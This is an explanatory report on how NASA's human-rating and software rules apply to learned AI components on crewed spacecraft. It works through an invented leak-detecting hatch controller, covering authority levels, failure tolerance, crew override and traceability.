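# Certifying AI Decision-Making for Crewed Spaceflight: Existing Rules, Missing Standards and the Evidence Needed

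## What human-rating is, and what AI does on crewed spacecraft today

Human-rating is the process by which NASA certifies that a space system can safely carry people on defined missions. It applies to rockets and capsules, as well as spacesuits, planetary bases and rovers that keep their occupants alive. NASA wrote the rules for software that engineers specify line by line. These rules fit poorly with software that learns its behaviour from data, such as the neural networks and language models that most people now mean by AI. No binding standard sets out how to certify such software for tasks on which lives depend. This gap has mattered little so far because AI aboard crewed spacecraft has been used for clerical work and experiments. It will matter more on missions where help from Earth arrives late or not at all.

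### The certificate and the two documents behind it

NASA's *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems* (2017), known as NPR 8705.2C, sets out who must do what, and when, in the human-rating process. A programme must obtain its certificate before the first crewed mission and maintain it for as long as the system flies. A separate standard, NASA-STD-8719.29, contains the technical requirements for what the spacecraft must be able to do. NASA (2023) created this standard by moving a chapter out of NPR 8705.2C without adding or changing any requirement, because the agency's drafting rules keep technical requirements out of its procedural directives. NASA still lists NPR 8705.2C among its directives, although its expiry date of 10 July 2025 has passed.

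NASA bases its definition of a human-rated system on three tenets. Human-rating means evaluating the total system and assuring that it can safely carry out the required missions, designing it so that people can interact with it to improve safety and mission success, and building in ways to recover the crew safely from hazardous situations. AI can bring these aims into conflict. For example, software could make a capsule safer on average but leave the crew unable to follow or interrupt what it does, which would serve the first tenet and undermine the second.

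NASA still reproduces A. Bond's 1988 definition of human-rating, then called man-rating, which already covered "the total system, both hardware and software", from design through certification.

NASA certifies the whole crewed space system, which includes everything that the crew occupies and that keeps them alive, plus everything physically attached to that. A propulsion module that reaches orbit alone and then docks with a crewed ship becomes part of the system, but the rocket that launched the module does not. Individual elements need no certificate of their own, although a programme manager may seek one. The certificate covers only the system's reference missions, which the programme has described in advance. Under these rules, NASA would normally certify an AI only as part of a vehicle, for particular missions, and a team that wanted to put the same AI into a different vehicle would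 have to make the case again.

Certification allows some risk. NASA's limit is a 1 in 500 probability of losing the crew during ascent or descent. Analysts calculate this loss-of-crew probability from models of what could go wrong. Because the models rest on assumptions, NASA treats the result as only one part of the case for safety. The engines, heat shield and parachutes also contribute to the total risk, so any single software function can account for only a small share of the 1 in 500.

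### Four terms

NASA uses "catastrophic event" to mean one that kills or permanently disables at least one person aboard, or that destroys a major part of the crewed system in a way that could do so. Even an injury that is far from fatal counts if it leaves an astronaut unable to return to the work they trained for.

Critical software is any software whose behaviour could lead to a catastrophic event or to an abort, a forced early return of the crew to Earth. The definition covers ground-control software, so moving a computation to Houston does not exempt it. It also covers software that could force an early return but could not injure anyone. On a plain reading, it includes software that only gives advice, if a person could die from following bad advice.

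The other two terms, automated and autonomous, are often used interchangeably in everyday English, but their formal definitions differ. Automated means that a machine, not a person, controls an operation. Autonomous means that a space system can operate without any system on Earth, including mission control. An astronaut who closes a valve by hand while out of radio contact is performing an autonomous operation that is not automated. If a computer in Houston commands the same valve, the operation is automated but not autonomous. NASA sometimes mixes the terms too. Its software handbook repeats the formal definition of autonomous, then recommends "autonomous control algorithms" that manage critical functions without human intervention.

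### Machines already make life-or-death decisions

A rocket can go from working normally to exploding faster than a person can react. NASA therefore requires a crewed system to monitor the launch vehicle during ascent and to start an abort automatically when it detects an impending catastrophic failure. In an abort, the capsule separates from the rocket and carries the crew away. The programme chooses which measurements to monitor, and NASA acknowledges that some failures will give no detectable warning.

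The crew and the ground controllers must also be able to start an ascent abort themselves, since they will probably have more data than the automatic system. But NASA does not rely on them to do it, because the time between the start of a hazard and the harm it causes, called the time to effect, is too short for human judgement. Some rockets also carry a destruct system to protect people below. For the same reason, the destruct command must start the abort automatically, and the destruction must be delayed until the capsule can get clear. NASA credits abort systems with saving the crews of two Soyuz spacecraft whose launch vehicles failed.

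NASA already requires crewed spacecraft to have software that can trigger an abort automatically. Engineers accept this software largely because they can inspect it. For each measurement, they can write down a limit and the reason for it, then test whether the software triggers an abort above the limit and not below it. AI would differ from this software by making decisions whose criteria nobody wrote down.

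### What changes when the behaviour is learned

In an invented example, software closes a hatch between two modules to isolate an air leak. An engineer working in the conventional way begins with a requirement: if the pressure in a module falls by more than a set amount within a set number of seconds, and at least two of three sensors agree, the software shall close the hatch. A programmer turns the requirement into code. A reviewer can trace each line of code back to the requirement, and a tester can feed in pressure drops just over and just under the limit. If the hatch closes when it should have stayed open, someone can find the faulty line or find that the requirement was wrong.

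A team could build the same invented function as a learned component, meaning one whose behaviour comes from training on data. It would collect pressure records, some from leaks and some from harmless events, and label each one. A training program would then adjust the numerical weights of a neural network until its answers matched the labels as closely as possible. In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

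(1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is one of the N pressure records, yᵢ is its label, f is the network's answer and L is a penalty for getting that answer wrong. The expression contains no pressure limit and no rule about sensors. It contains N examples. Whatever the network does about leaks comes from those examples and from the way the training program fitted them.

A neural network can still have a top-level requirement, such as closing the hatch for a leak and leaving it open otherwise, but there is nothing readable between that requirement and the weights for a reviewer to trace. Running every line of the program proves little, because the network performs much the same arithmetic for every input. The training data replaces part of the requirements, so a gap in the data can become a gap in the behaviour. A programmer who corrects a faulty line can usually say what else depends on it,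 but retraining a network to fix one case may shift any of the weights and make it handle another case worse.

Unfamiliar inputs are the most serious problem. Suppose the team that built the hypothetical hatch software had no records of a cabin cooling quickly, which also lowers the pressure. The network would still produce an output, possibly with high confidence, because by default a network produces an output for every input and has no built-in way to flag an unfamiliar one.

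Conventional code can also fail in situations nobody foresaw, and NASA accepts that it is very difficult to prove that complex software of any kind has no hazardous behaviour. But with conventional code, a reviewer reading the written requirements for the hatch might notice beforehand that none of them deals with temperature. A file of weights contains no such list, so the reviewer has to look for the omission in the data or by experiment.

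Some writers on spaceflight have expressed this worry as a doubt about AI's intelligence. Tremper (2026), in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, judged that AI was not yet intelligent enough to navigate the unknown and keep travellers safe. Camp (2026), presenting that article to investors in *Space tech*, concluded that software should do the heavy computation and human experts should keep making the final decisions. AI has been improving fast enough that judgments about its intelligence may soon be out of date. But even if a far more capable model might well handle an unfamiliar leak correctly, NASA would still need grounds for believing so before the flight.

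### What AI does now, in and near human spaceflight

The AI that has drawn the most notice on the International Space Station is a language model that logs radio sessions, drafts messages to Earth and prepares reports. It runs aboard the station without servers on the ground, according to an account by the cosmonaut Sergey Kud-Sverchkov relayed in Mail.ru's *ИИ впервые в космосе*. He called this the first use of a large language model by a crew on the station. In the Russian news item *ИИ уже работает на МКС* (July 2026), Sergey Krikalev, who oversees crewed programmes at the Russian space agency Roscosmos, described it more modestly as part of an experimental programme that helps the crew with daily reports.

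In the early account, the assistant was already coping with the station's noise, abbreviations and mixture of Russian and English. Two days after landing on 26 July 2026, however, the cosmonaut Kud-Sverchkov said that the system was still in testing, had not yet become a real assistant and needed further work in all three areas, according to Sputnik's *俄宇航员：国际空间站上的人工智能系统尚未真正成为乘组的助手* (2026). This later assessment deserves more weight because he had used the tool for months.

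The model is unlikely to harm a crew in its present job, because people read what it writes and it controls no equipment, though a garbled report might mislead someone on the ground. Wukong AI, an assistant on China's Tiangong station since 2025, answers the crew's questions, including questions about procedures. A wrong answer there could do more damage than a badly written log, but only if a person acted on it. The presence of these tools in orbit does not mean that they passed human-rating. NPR 8705.2C exempts the International Space Station, which relies on its own policies and procedures for certification, and it does not apply to foreign systems unless an agreement provides for it.

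Robots bring moving parts into the cabin. NASA's Astrobee robots, cubes about 30 centimetres on a side, have flown around the station on electric fans since 2019. They mostly use conventional navigation software, though researchers have begun testing learned planners on them. They are slow and light, so a collision with a crew member would fall far short of a catastrophic event. Larger robots may follow. Carroll (2026), in *NASA Equips Astronauts, Industry with Robotic Intelligence*, described robots that could take over routine tasks on long Moon missions and leave the crew more time for science. The article's picture shows a robotic arm lifting a bag through an opening much like a spacecraft hatch. An arm that stalled there during a leak would keep the hatch from closing. NASA's standard for crew health and habitability already has a requirement headed "No Drag-Throughs", which keeps cables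 and hoses out of hatchways for much the same reason.

Other planned uses of AI could kill a crew member. At a conference in April 2026, Andrey Babkin, deputy head of Russia's Gagarin Cosmonaut Training Center, described plans for a voice assistant for spacewalks. According to Ferra.ru's *В России разработают ИИ-помощника для космонавтов* (2026), the assistant would start with basic functions and later let cosmonauts control scientific instruments by voice. One day, a robot might also retrieve a crew member who has drifted away from the station. If that robot misunderstood a shouted command, or grabbed a cosmonaut who had given none, the result could be a catastrophic event in NASA's sense. Babkin called the idea bold and made it conditional on reliability. Medical assistants, which have so far been tested on the ground, are also a dangerous use, even though they only support a person's decision,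 because a missed diagnosis can leave an astronaut permanently disabled.

The best-documented case comes from an uncrewed mission. On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along the rim of Jezero Crater on Mars, following routes planned by a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran the demonstration with the AI company Anthropic, using its Claude models. For 28 years, human planners had studied the terrain and sketched routes as a series of waypoints, the fixed places where a rover takes up its next instructions, usually no more than 100 metres apart. In the demonstration, the model analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and generated a continuous path with its waypoints.

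Before sending that path to Mars, engineers ran the drive commands through a digital twin, a virtual replica of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. ScienceAlert explained that once the rover had its waypoints, its auto-navigation system took over, processing images while it drove. In NASA's vocabulary, the driving was both automated and autonomous, while the route planning was automated but not autonomous, because it took place on Earth.

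No crew was at risk, but of all the present uses this one comes closest to something a certifier could assess, because a learned component made a proposal, engineers checked it with conventional tools, and established flight software carried it out. The arrangement depended on the rover being able to sit still for a day while engineers finished their checks, and a crew in a leaking cabin would not have that time.

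### Why anyone wants the decision made on board

In April 2026 NASA's Artemis II mission took four astronauts around the Moon in the Orion capsule. On 2 April, about 15 minutes before the engine burn that would send them there, a message warned the crew of a suspected cabin leak. *'Cabin leak suspected'* (Dobrijevic, 2026) reports the recollections of the pilot, Victor Glover, and suggests that a warning only five minutes later could have changed everything. Jeremy Hansen, another crew member, told an interviewer during the flight that the message had raised the prospect of cancelling the burn, putting on spacesuits and working out how to get home within a day. Houston confirmed that the cabin pressure looked good, and the crew's own readings agreed, according to *Mensagem de alerta causou 'pequena surpresa' a astronautas da Artemis 2* (Folhapress, 2026). The alarm was false, and the burn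 went ahead.

That exchange worked because a radio signal took about a second at most to travel between Earth and Orion. Four days later, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 6*, Orion passed behind the Moon, which blocks radio, at 6:44 p.m. Eastern time on 6 April, and contact returned about 40 minutes later. During the blackout, Orion made its closest approach to the lunar surface and, two minutes later, reached its greatest distance from Earth, 252,756 miles (about 407,000 kilometres). If the leak message had come then, the crew would have had to judge it alone.

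Around the Moon, engineers can shorten or remove communication blackouts without AI. Michael Collins lost contact for 48 minutes while orbiting alone on Apollo 11 in 1969, and Newsbomb's *Artemis II* mentions plans by NASA and other organisations for relay satellites that would keep crews in continuous contact. Relays cannot remove the signal delay to Mars, which is roughly 4 to 24 minutes each way, depending on the planets' positions. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives a figure of about twenty minutes. At the average distance of 225 million kilometres, the one-way delay is 12.5 minutes. A crew that got a leak warning 15 minutes before a burn and immediately asked Houston about it would hear back 25 minutes later, ten minutes after the burn was due.

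These delays make a strong case for autonomy but a weaker one for AI. NASA already requires that a crewed system be able to carry out the functions that keep people alive without help from Earth, and a trained crew with good instruments can do much of that. Advocates of a learned component must also show that the crew may be asleep, injured or too slow for the hazard in question, and that ordinary software with fixed limits would handle it worse. The false alarm on Artemis II is a difficult example for them, because software with the authority to act on that one message might have cancelled a flight to the Moon in a sound spacecraft.

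## Defining the decision and how much authority the AI gets

A leak warning can lead to several decisions. The Artemis II crew could have cancelled their engine burn, put on their spacesuits or closed a hatch, and each choice would have caused different problems if the warning had been false. A team that wants to give one of these decisions to an AI has to say which one, and describe it closely enough that someone outside the team could tell a right answer from a wrong one. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) recommended asking applicants for such a description before discussing any detailed route to approval. The agency's questions include which decision the system may influence, the limits of its intended use and what it should not be used for.

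### Inputs, outputs and the two ways to fail

In the invented example, a learned component detects an air leak and closes the hatch between two modules, each holding 50 cubic metres of air. The component described so far reads only pressure records, which are not enough. While the hatch is open, air moves between the modules so easily that their pressures fall together, so the readings cannot show which module has the hole. Nor do they show where the crew are, and over a short period a cooling cabin can look like a small leak. The component therefore also needs at least the air temperature, the sound of escaping air, the position of the hatch and some means of locating people. Each added input needs its own training data and can fail in its own way.

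Software that decides whether to close a hatch needs a third output, "cannot tell", in addition to "close the hatch" and "leave it open". A neural network does not flag unfamiliar inputs by itself, so the team has to build this output and decide what the spacecraft does when it appears.

The next step is to identify the worst outcomes. NASA's *SWE-205*, the page of the agency's software handbook on identifying safety-critical software, describes a software safety analysis that typically begins with must-work and must-not-work functions. A must-work function causes harm if it fails to happen when needed, and a must-not-work function causes harm if it happens when not needed. Isolating the leak is a must-work function, because if the software misses the leak, both modules lose their air and the whole crew could die. Closing the hatch is a must-not-work function when it could crush someone passing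 through or trap them in the leaking module. Because the same command isolates the leak and can harm a crew member, making the software more likely to close the hatch also makes wrong closures more likely, unless it gets better at telling the situations apart.

NASA's example of solar array deployment has the same difficulty. The arrays must deploy, but not early. The software must therefore leave the deployment devices unpowered when it starts up, and issue the arm and fire commands in the correct order before it removes an inhibit, a design feature that prevents a function from operating.

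NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) defines a safe state as one in which the system inhibits its hazards and every hazardous actuator, or moving device, is in a non-hazardous condition. Folded solar arrays are safe until someone needs them, and a Mars rover can usually stop when its software is uncertain. The hatch is harder in one respect, because neither of its positions is safe in every situation. An open hatch is dangerous during a leak, and a closing one is dangerous to anyone in the way. Doing nothing is therefore not always a safe default, so the team has to write down which position is safer in each situation, including those in which the software cannot determine what is happening.

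### How long the crew has

The time to effect of a leak depends mainly on the size of the hole. Air escaping into a vacuum reaches the speed of sound at the narrowest point of the hole, a condition engineers call choked flow. For air at 293 K, or about 20 °C, an ideal hole passes 198 cubic metres of cabin air per second for each square metre of opening. Each second the cabin loses the fraction 198A/V of whatever air it still holds, where A is the area of the hole in square metres and V the cabin volume in cubic metres. The time for the pressure to fall from P₀ to P₁ is then

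t = V/(198 A) × ln(P₀/P₁).

With the hatch open, V is 100 cubic metres. Suppose the team wants the hatch closed before the pressure falls from 101.3 kPa (sea-level pressure) to 70 kPa. The natural logarithm of the pressure ratio is 0.37. A 1 square centimetre hole leaves 5,050 × 0.37 seconds, or about 31 minutes. A 10 square centimetre hole leaves a tenth of that, about 3 minutes.

The team would have to defend its choice of a 70 kPa limit. That is roughly the air pressure at an altitude of 3,000 metres, where most people can still think and work, so it leaves a margin before anyone comes to harm. A limit of 47 kPa, the pressure at 6,000 metres, would double both times but leave the crew in air too thin for clear thinking.

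The formula also assumes that the cabin air stays at a constant temperature. In a fast leak, the remaining air expands and cools, which lowers the pressure further. If the walls supplied no heat, the time would fall from 3 minutes to about 2.3. A ragged hole passes less air than an ideal one, which lengthens the time, but a cautious team would plan on the shorter figure.

At the average distance of Mars, a question to Houston and its answer take 25 minutes. With the small hole, that would leave the crew 6 minutes, minus the time Houston needs to think. With the large hole, the crew would reach the limit before an answer could arrive, since the round trip takes at least 6 minutes even when Mars is closest.

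A sleeping crew also needs time to respond. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it takes two minutes for someone to wake and read the display, two to find out where everyone is and one to reach the hatch and close it. The crew could do all this if they had 31 minutes, but not if they had 3. A real team would have to measure these times in drills, with alarms in the middle of the night, because people think slowly for a while after waking.

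The software also uses part of the available time. NASA's *Requirements Mapping Matrix* requires safety-critical software to respond to abnormal conditions "within the time needed to prevent a hazardous event". For the large hole, detecting the leak, deciding what to do and closing the hatch must together take no more than 3 minutes. Closing the hatch would save the others but halve the volume of air available to anyone left on the leaking side. The pressure there would fall to 70 kPa in about a minute and a half, halving that person's time to get out or find an oxygen mask.

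### Who can intervene, and where the software may be used

The people who can intervene change during a mission. At different times they might be an astronaut beside the hatch, a crew that is asleep or out on a spacewalk, or only Houston. NASA's requirement on autonomous operation is only that the functions keeping people alive must work without Earth. *HR-39*, NASA's handbook page on that requirement, adds that if the crew is unavailable or incapacitated, the system should be able to make itself safe without help from Earth or the crew. Handbook guidance does not bind a programme, but reviewers who follow it will ask what the hatch does when everyone aboard is unconscious.

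The team defines the operating envelope last because it depends on all the earlier answers. The envelope, which aviation regulators call the operational design domain, is the stated range of conditions within which the team has shown the component to be safe. For the hatch, it would give ranges for cabin pressure, temperature and leak size. It would also name excluded situations, such as a deliberate release of air before a spacewalk, or a fire, where closing a hatch may be right but for reasons the component never learned.

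A common mistake is to describe the cabin conditions the network will face but leave out sensor failures. The team then trains and tests the network only on records from working sensors, so good results don't show how it performs when one fails. Debris that punctures the hull can also cut a sensor cable, so sensors are more likely to fail during a real leak than at any other time. EASA suggests that regulators ask whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, and a leak with one failed sensor should be one of the first conditions they check.

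NASA's guidance does not allow software to trigger a critical sequence on the input of a single sensor. An envelope for the hatch should therefore define what happens with three working pressure sensors, with two and with one. In the invented example, the software might be allowed to close the hatch while at least two sensors agree, but only to sound an alarm when one is left.

### Whether the software is safety-critical, and which class it belongs to

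With the decision on paper, the project manager and the safety organisation can settle two formal questions. NASA asks them to determine for each software component whether it is safety-critical. It is if it meets any one of five criteria:

- It causes or contributes to a hazardous condition or event.
- It provides control or mitigation for one.
- It controls safety-critical functions.
- It mitigates damage if a hazardous event occurs.
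- It detects, reports and takes corrective action when the system reaches a potentially hazardous state.

Under NASA's standard, software is safety-critical if it meets any one of five criteria, and the hatch software meets all five. This category is broader than "critical software" in the human-rating rules, which concerns catastrophic events and aborts. NASA's standard also covers severe injury, major damage and mission failure, so software can be safety-critical with nobody aboard.

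The classification would be less obvious for a version that only displayed a recommendation. Its advice could still contribute to a hazard, which is the first criterion, although a team might argue that the fifth does not apply because the software would detect and report without taking corrective action. NASA's questions for finding software causes of a hazard cover software that displays data used to make safety-critical decisions or issues a warning on which an operational control depends. The classification has to follow from the hazard analysis. A team that wants to avoid it could not just call the tool advisory, but would have to show in that analysis that something independent of the software protects the crew.

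The second question is the software class, which determines how many of NASA's engineering requirements apply. NASA (2022) uses six classes, from A for human-rated space systems down to F for general business computing. Class A includes software that the spacecraft needs to sustain a safe, habitable environment for the crew, such as software for life support and failure detection. The hatch software belongs in Class A, even if it also fits a lower class, because a project must use the highest class that applies.

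Learned components often start as experiments on an office computer, which can be Class E, the class for exploring a design concept. Class E software cannot be safety-critical or support flight tests. Once a programme agrees to fly the prototype, even as a test, NASA says the team should upgrade it to the class that matches its use. Missing paperwork for ordinary code is tedious to reconstruct, but a team that gathered its training data casually may be unable to trace where it came from and may have to gather it again.

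### Four levels of authority

The same detector may be allowed to advise, act after approval, act unless vetoed, or act alone. EASA instead sorts aviation AI by the relationship between the system and its human user. Its current scale runs from Level 0, processing information with no link to a decision, to Level 3, automated operation with little or no human intervention in real time.

| Authority level | What the hatch software does | If nobody responds | Nearest EASA level |
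|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Recommends closing the hatch | The hatch stays open | Level 1, assistance |
| Act after approval | Closes the hatch once someone agrees | The hatch stays open | Level 2, cooperation or collaboration |
| Act unless vetoed | Announces that it will close the hatch, waits, then closes it | The hatch closes | Level 2 if someone is watching, Level 3 if not |
| Act alone | Closes the hatch at once | The hatch closes | Level 3, advanced automation |

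According to *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* (2025), a person both makes the decision and carries it out at Level 1 of EASA's scale. Software that moves the hatch after a person approves is therefore at Level 2, because the software carries out the person's decision.

A system that acts unless vetoed has no fixed level on EASA's scale. It is supervised while an astronaut is at the controls, but the same software with the same settings comes close to Level 3 when the crew are asleep. *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* (Brat, 2021) reproduces an earlier version of the scale, which divided Level 3 into decisions a person could override and decisions a person could not. That division suits the hatch better, provided that "could override" requires someone to be awake.

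A single level may also be too coarse. *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* describes a scale from 0 to 5 that Badger, Hollaway and Taylor proposed for crewed deep-space vehicles. A designer applies the scale separately to perceiving, analysing, deciding and executing. The hatch software could then monitor for leaks without help but still need a person's agreement to move the door.

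Aviation guidance for the higher levels is still unsettled. EASA (2026) published a draft in June extending its technical guidance to Level 3, including operations with no human user present. Its first proposed AI regulations cover only systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and as of September the agency had not yet responded to public comments on the proposal, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

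EASA considers how severe a failure would be as well as how much authority the AI has. In late 2025, its policy for aircraft design initially accepted components trained on labelled examples only where a failure would be neither hazardous nor catastrophic. If a hatch failure could kill someone, a component controlling the hatch would not qualify, even if a person approved every closure.

### Choosing a level for the hatch

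Advising is the easiest authority to grant because an attentive crew can check their own instruments and ignore the component if it is wrong, as the Artemis II crew and Houston in effect did with their false warning. It also leaves the must-not-work side to people who can see whether anyone is in the doorway. But advice fails completely when nobody is awake, and the word "advisory" hides a mistake that this arrangement allows.

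If the large hole opens and the display recommends closing the hatch, the crew have 3 minutes and no quick way to check the recommendation. They would follow it just as promptly if it were wrong, so the software has made the decision, regardless of how the documents describe its role. The team can test for this by asking how the crew would check the advice and how long that would take. If the check takes longer than the time to effect, the team should assess the tool as though it acted alone.

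EASA applies similar reasoning to tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may need no qualification if someone independently verifies all its output, but it does if people rely on that output in safety-related work without such a check. The agency also warns that people may trust such systems too little. A crew woken by several false leak alarms may well ignore a real one.

If the AI closes the hatch only after approval, nobody has to spend time reaching it, and a person still decides whether to allow the dangerous movement. The Mars route planning of December 2025 worked in much the same way, with engineers checking the model's path before the rover drove it. However, the hatch stays open if nobody responds, so this arrangement does not protect an unconscious crew.

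Letting the AI act unless vetoed reverses the default, and spaceflight has precedents for it. The European Space Agency's Automated Transfer Vehicle, a cargo ship that flew between 2008 and 2014, controlled its own docking with the International Space Station while the station's crew could override it. A veto is useful only if there is time to use it. Suppose detection takes half a minute and the hatch needs another half minute to close. With the large hole, about 2 minutes remain for the veto, which is too short for a sleeping crew that needs 5 minutes to respond. NASA also requires an operator's override to take at least two independent actions, which protects against accidental overrides but takes a little more time. With the small hole, the software could wait 10 minutes for an objection and still have 20 minutes left.

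The remaining level lets the software act alone. With the large hole and a sleeping or unconscious crew, the hatch closes about 2 minutes sooner than when the software acts unless vetoed, because the software does not wait for a veto that nobody could give. Abort systems already have this authority, so any objection to granting it here has to be about this particular system, which would close a heavy door near people for reasons that nobody wrote down.

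The leak rates weaken the case for giving a learned component this authority. The large hole initially lowers the pressure by 12 kPa a minute. Cooling the cabin air by one degree lowers the pressure by about 0.35 kPa, so the air would have to cool by some 35 degrees in a minute to imitate that leak. Ordinary software with a fixed limit could therefore recognise the leak. The small hole initially lowers the pressure by 1.2 kPa a minute, as would a fault that cooled the air by three or four degrees a minute. A network that had learned to combine pressure, temperature and sound might do better than a fixed limit here, but the crew also have half an hour to respond. On these numbers, a team would do better to let conventional software act alone on fast leaks and have the learned component advise on slow ones, or act on them after approval.

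Locating people is harder for conventional software. A light beam across the opening, like the one in a lift door, would stop the hatch from closing on someone, but it would not detect an injured astronaut lying in the leaking module. Learned components are far better than written rules at tasks like recognising that astronaut from camera images. A team could use one to hold the hatch open for a few seconds longer, or to tell the others where to look. Even holding the hatch open gives the component some authority, because the rest of the crew loses air every second the hatch stays open.

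## What NASA's present rules require, and where they stop for learned software

The team building the hypothetical hatch software now has a decision, an operating envelope, a software class and some candidate levels of authority, but it still has to work out which rules it must satisfy. NASA's *Human Rated Software Requirements*, Topic 7.24 of the agency's software handbook, identifies these as the Class A requirements of NPR 7150.2D and the software clauses of NASA-STD-8719.29, the human-rating standard. NASA counts 14 such clauses, but this is at best a starting point because it omits the clause on automatic aborts, which depend on software.

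Neither set of requirements mentions machine learning. The human-rating clauses mostly concern the spacecraft as a whole, so a programme can often comply with a learned component on board, provided that something else protects the crew. The Class A rules concern the software's internals and fit learned components much less well. A learned component cannot meet some of these rules, and it meets others so easily that a reviewer learns nothing from a pass, which is arguably worse.

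### Failures and faults

Clause 4.3.1 requires at least single failure tolerance to catastrophic events, meaning that the system keeps the capability it needs after one failure. The usual evidence is a failure modes and effects analysis, which lists how each part can fail and the effects, and a fault tree, which starts from the catastrophe and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers then identify the backup that covers each failure.

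A second identical valve is often a good backup because two valves rarely stick at the same moment, but two copies of a neural network with the same weights and sensor readings make the same mistakes. Suppose the hatch network misses one leak in 1,000. Adding a second network that failed independently would reduce that to one in a million, while adding a copy would leave it at one in 1,000. NASA already warns that similar redundancy can be ineffective when a system fails because of conditions nobody anticipated, and it tells hazard analysts to consider the case of redundant computers running the same software. The programme therefore needs a backup that works differently from the network.

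NASA allows some hazards to go without failure tolerance. A spacecraft cannot have a spare hull, so engineers build the hull to approved standards and with a margin, making it strong enough to withstand more than the highest expected load. NASA can treat other hazards the same way with the agreement of the director of its Johnson Space Center and the Technical Authorities, who are officials funded independently of the programme. But this approach depends on approved standards and margins, and nobody has approved any for a neural network.

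NASA does not let a programme count emergency equipment towards failure tolerance, because such equipment acts after a hazard has begun and may not prevent the catastrophe. NASA's example is a fire extinguisher. Software that closes a hatch once air is escaping seems to fit the same description. If so, the programme could not count the software towards failure tolerance for a punctured hull, but it would have to guard against a new catastrophic event, a wrong closure that kills someone. The software's benefit would appear only in the loss-of-crew estimate, where NASA considers how well survival measures work.

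Clause 4.3.5 leaves the most room for AI. It requires a way to mitigate hazardous behaviour by critical software where that behaviour would cause a catastrophic event. NASA counts erroneous outputs as hazardous behaviour, so a neural network's wrong answers are covered. The evidence concerns the safeguards around the software, such as inhibits, monitors and crew controls. Engineers test these by fault injection, deliberately corrupting data or breaking a part to see whether the protection works.

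They can do this for the hatch without understanding the network. They force its output to "close" while a dummy lies in the doorway and check that the light beam stops the door. Then they force the output to "leave it open" during a simulated leak and check that something else raises the alarm before the pressure reaches the limit. If nothing does, the programme has not met the clause, however accurate the network is.

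Under clauses 4.3.6 and 4.3.7, the system must detect and announce faults that affect critical systems or the crew's health, and must be able to isolate and recover from faults that would be catastrophic. NASA defines a fault as any undesired system state, which includes software anomalies as well as breakdowns. For ordinary software, the evidence includes range checks on inputs, fault injection, and watchdog timers, which restart a program that has stopped responding. These tools will catch a crashed network or a dead sensor, but they will miss a wrong answer from a working network, because the program finishes on time and every number is within range.

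A learned component, such as a leak detector, may therefore report faults in other systems reliably but miss its own. NASA acknowledges that engineers cannot detect every catastrophic fault in time. A team would struggle to rely on that allowance here, because NASA also expects protection against any fault identified during development, and every team that trains a network knows in advance that it may mishandle unfamiliar inputs.

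Clause 4.3.8 requires health and status data that help people resolve anomalies during and after the mission. The software can easily meet this requirement by recording each input and output so that engineers can replay a decision exactly, but the replay will not show why the software made a mistake.

### Working without Earth, and under the crew's control

Clause 4.3.9 requires functions whose loss would be catastrophic to work without support from Earth. A natural test is to switch off the radio link and exercise each function. A neural network stored on board passes as easily as any other program, but however good a model is, it fails if it runs on a server in Houston.

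NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* (Topic 8.25 of the handbook) recommends that teams monitor AI in operation for drift, a change over time in the data it receives or in what those data mean, and suggests sending low-confidence cases to a person for review. In Earth orbit, a specialist on the ground could do that review. Supervision is harder near Mars, where a crew member would have to do the review or the software would have to fall back on a default. If a life-support network needs ground monitoring to stay safe, it depends on Earth again, and the test with the radio off would not reveal this because drift takes longer to develop than the test lasts.

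Clause 4.4.1 requires that the crew can monitor, operate and control a system where this is necessary for the mission, or would prevent a catastrophic event or an abort. NASA explains monitoring as the ability to determine the vehicle's location, its condition and what it is doing. The evidence of compliance comes from displays, controls and trials with crews. A learned component makes the clause little harder to meet, because the display and the hatch handle are conventional. The crew can see that the software has decided to close the hatch and can work the hatch themselves. The clause does not require them to know why the software made that decision.

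Clause 4.4.2 also requires a way to override automation by hand, except where the change to manual control would itself cause a catastrophic event. If the override switch sits between the network's output and the hatch motor, the network cannot block it, and a simple test will show this. The exception is harder to apply because someone has to list in advance the states in which a handover would be dangerous. Design documents name the states for conventional software, but a network may behave differently in states that nobody has identified.

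Clause 4.5.1 requires that the crew be able to manually control the spacecraft's path and attitude (the direction it points) in flight. NASA exempts the atmospheric part of the launch, roughly the first 100,000 feet (30 kilometres), where the loads on the rocket leave no useful choice. At a minimum, manual control means that the crew can bypass the automated guidance and command any path that the flight control system can fly. Choosing among options that the guidance has prepared does not count, so an AI that drew up three good courses home and let the crew pick one would not meet this clause.

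Whether a spacecraft with a learned component can meet requirement 4.5.1 depends on what the component does. Guidance software chooses the path, and the crew can bypass a learned version of it. Flight control software turns stick movements into thruster firings, so the crew's commands would pass through a learned version. NASA describes an independent flight control system as the most robust way to comply, and a programme with a learned flight controller would probably have no other way. Part of the evidence is pilots' ratings of the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best. NASA expects scores of 1 to 3 when nothing has failed. Good scores for a learned controller would cover only the manoeuvres the pilots flew. With a conventional controller, engineers can also analyse the equations to see what happens between those manoeuvres.

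### Tracing a requirement into a network

NPR 7150.2D, the source of the Class A rules, requires two-way traceability. A reviewer can follow the links from a hazard down to the requirement, the design, the code and the test, or from a piece of code back up. NASA specifies six kinds of link. One joins higher-level requirements to software requirements, four join software requirements to hazards, design components, tests and defects, and one joins design components to code.

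The hatch team can supply four of the six links. Its requirement to close the hatch during a leak is linked to a higher requirement to keep the crew alive, to a hazard, to tests and to any defects the tests reveal. The team cannot supply the other two, which run from the requirement through the design to the code. It chose the number of layers and neurons because they trained well, and no particular neuron checks the sensors. Cofer (2023), in slides on trustworthy machine learning, calls the traceability objectives irrelevant because no neuron, weight or line of code embodies a design choice that traces to a particular requirement.

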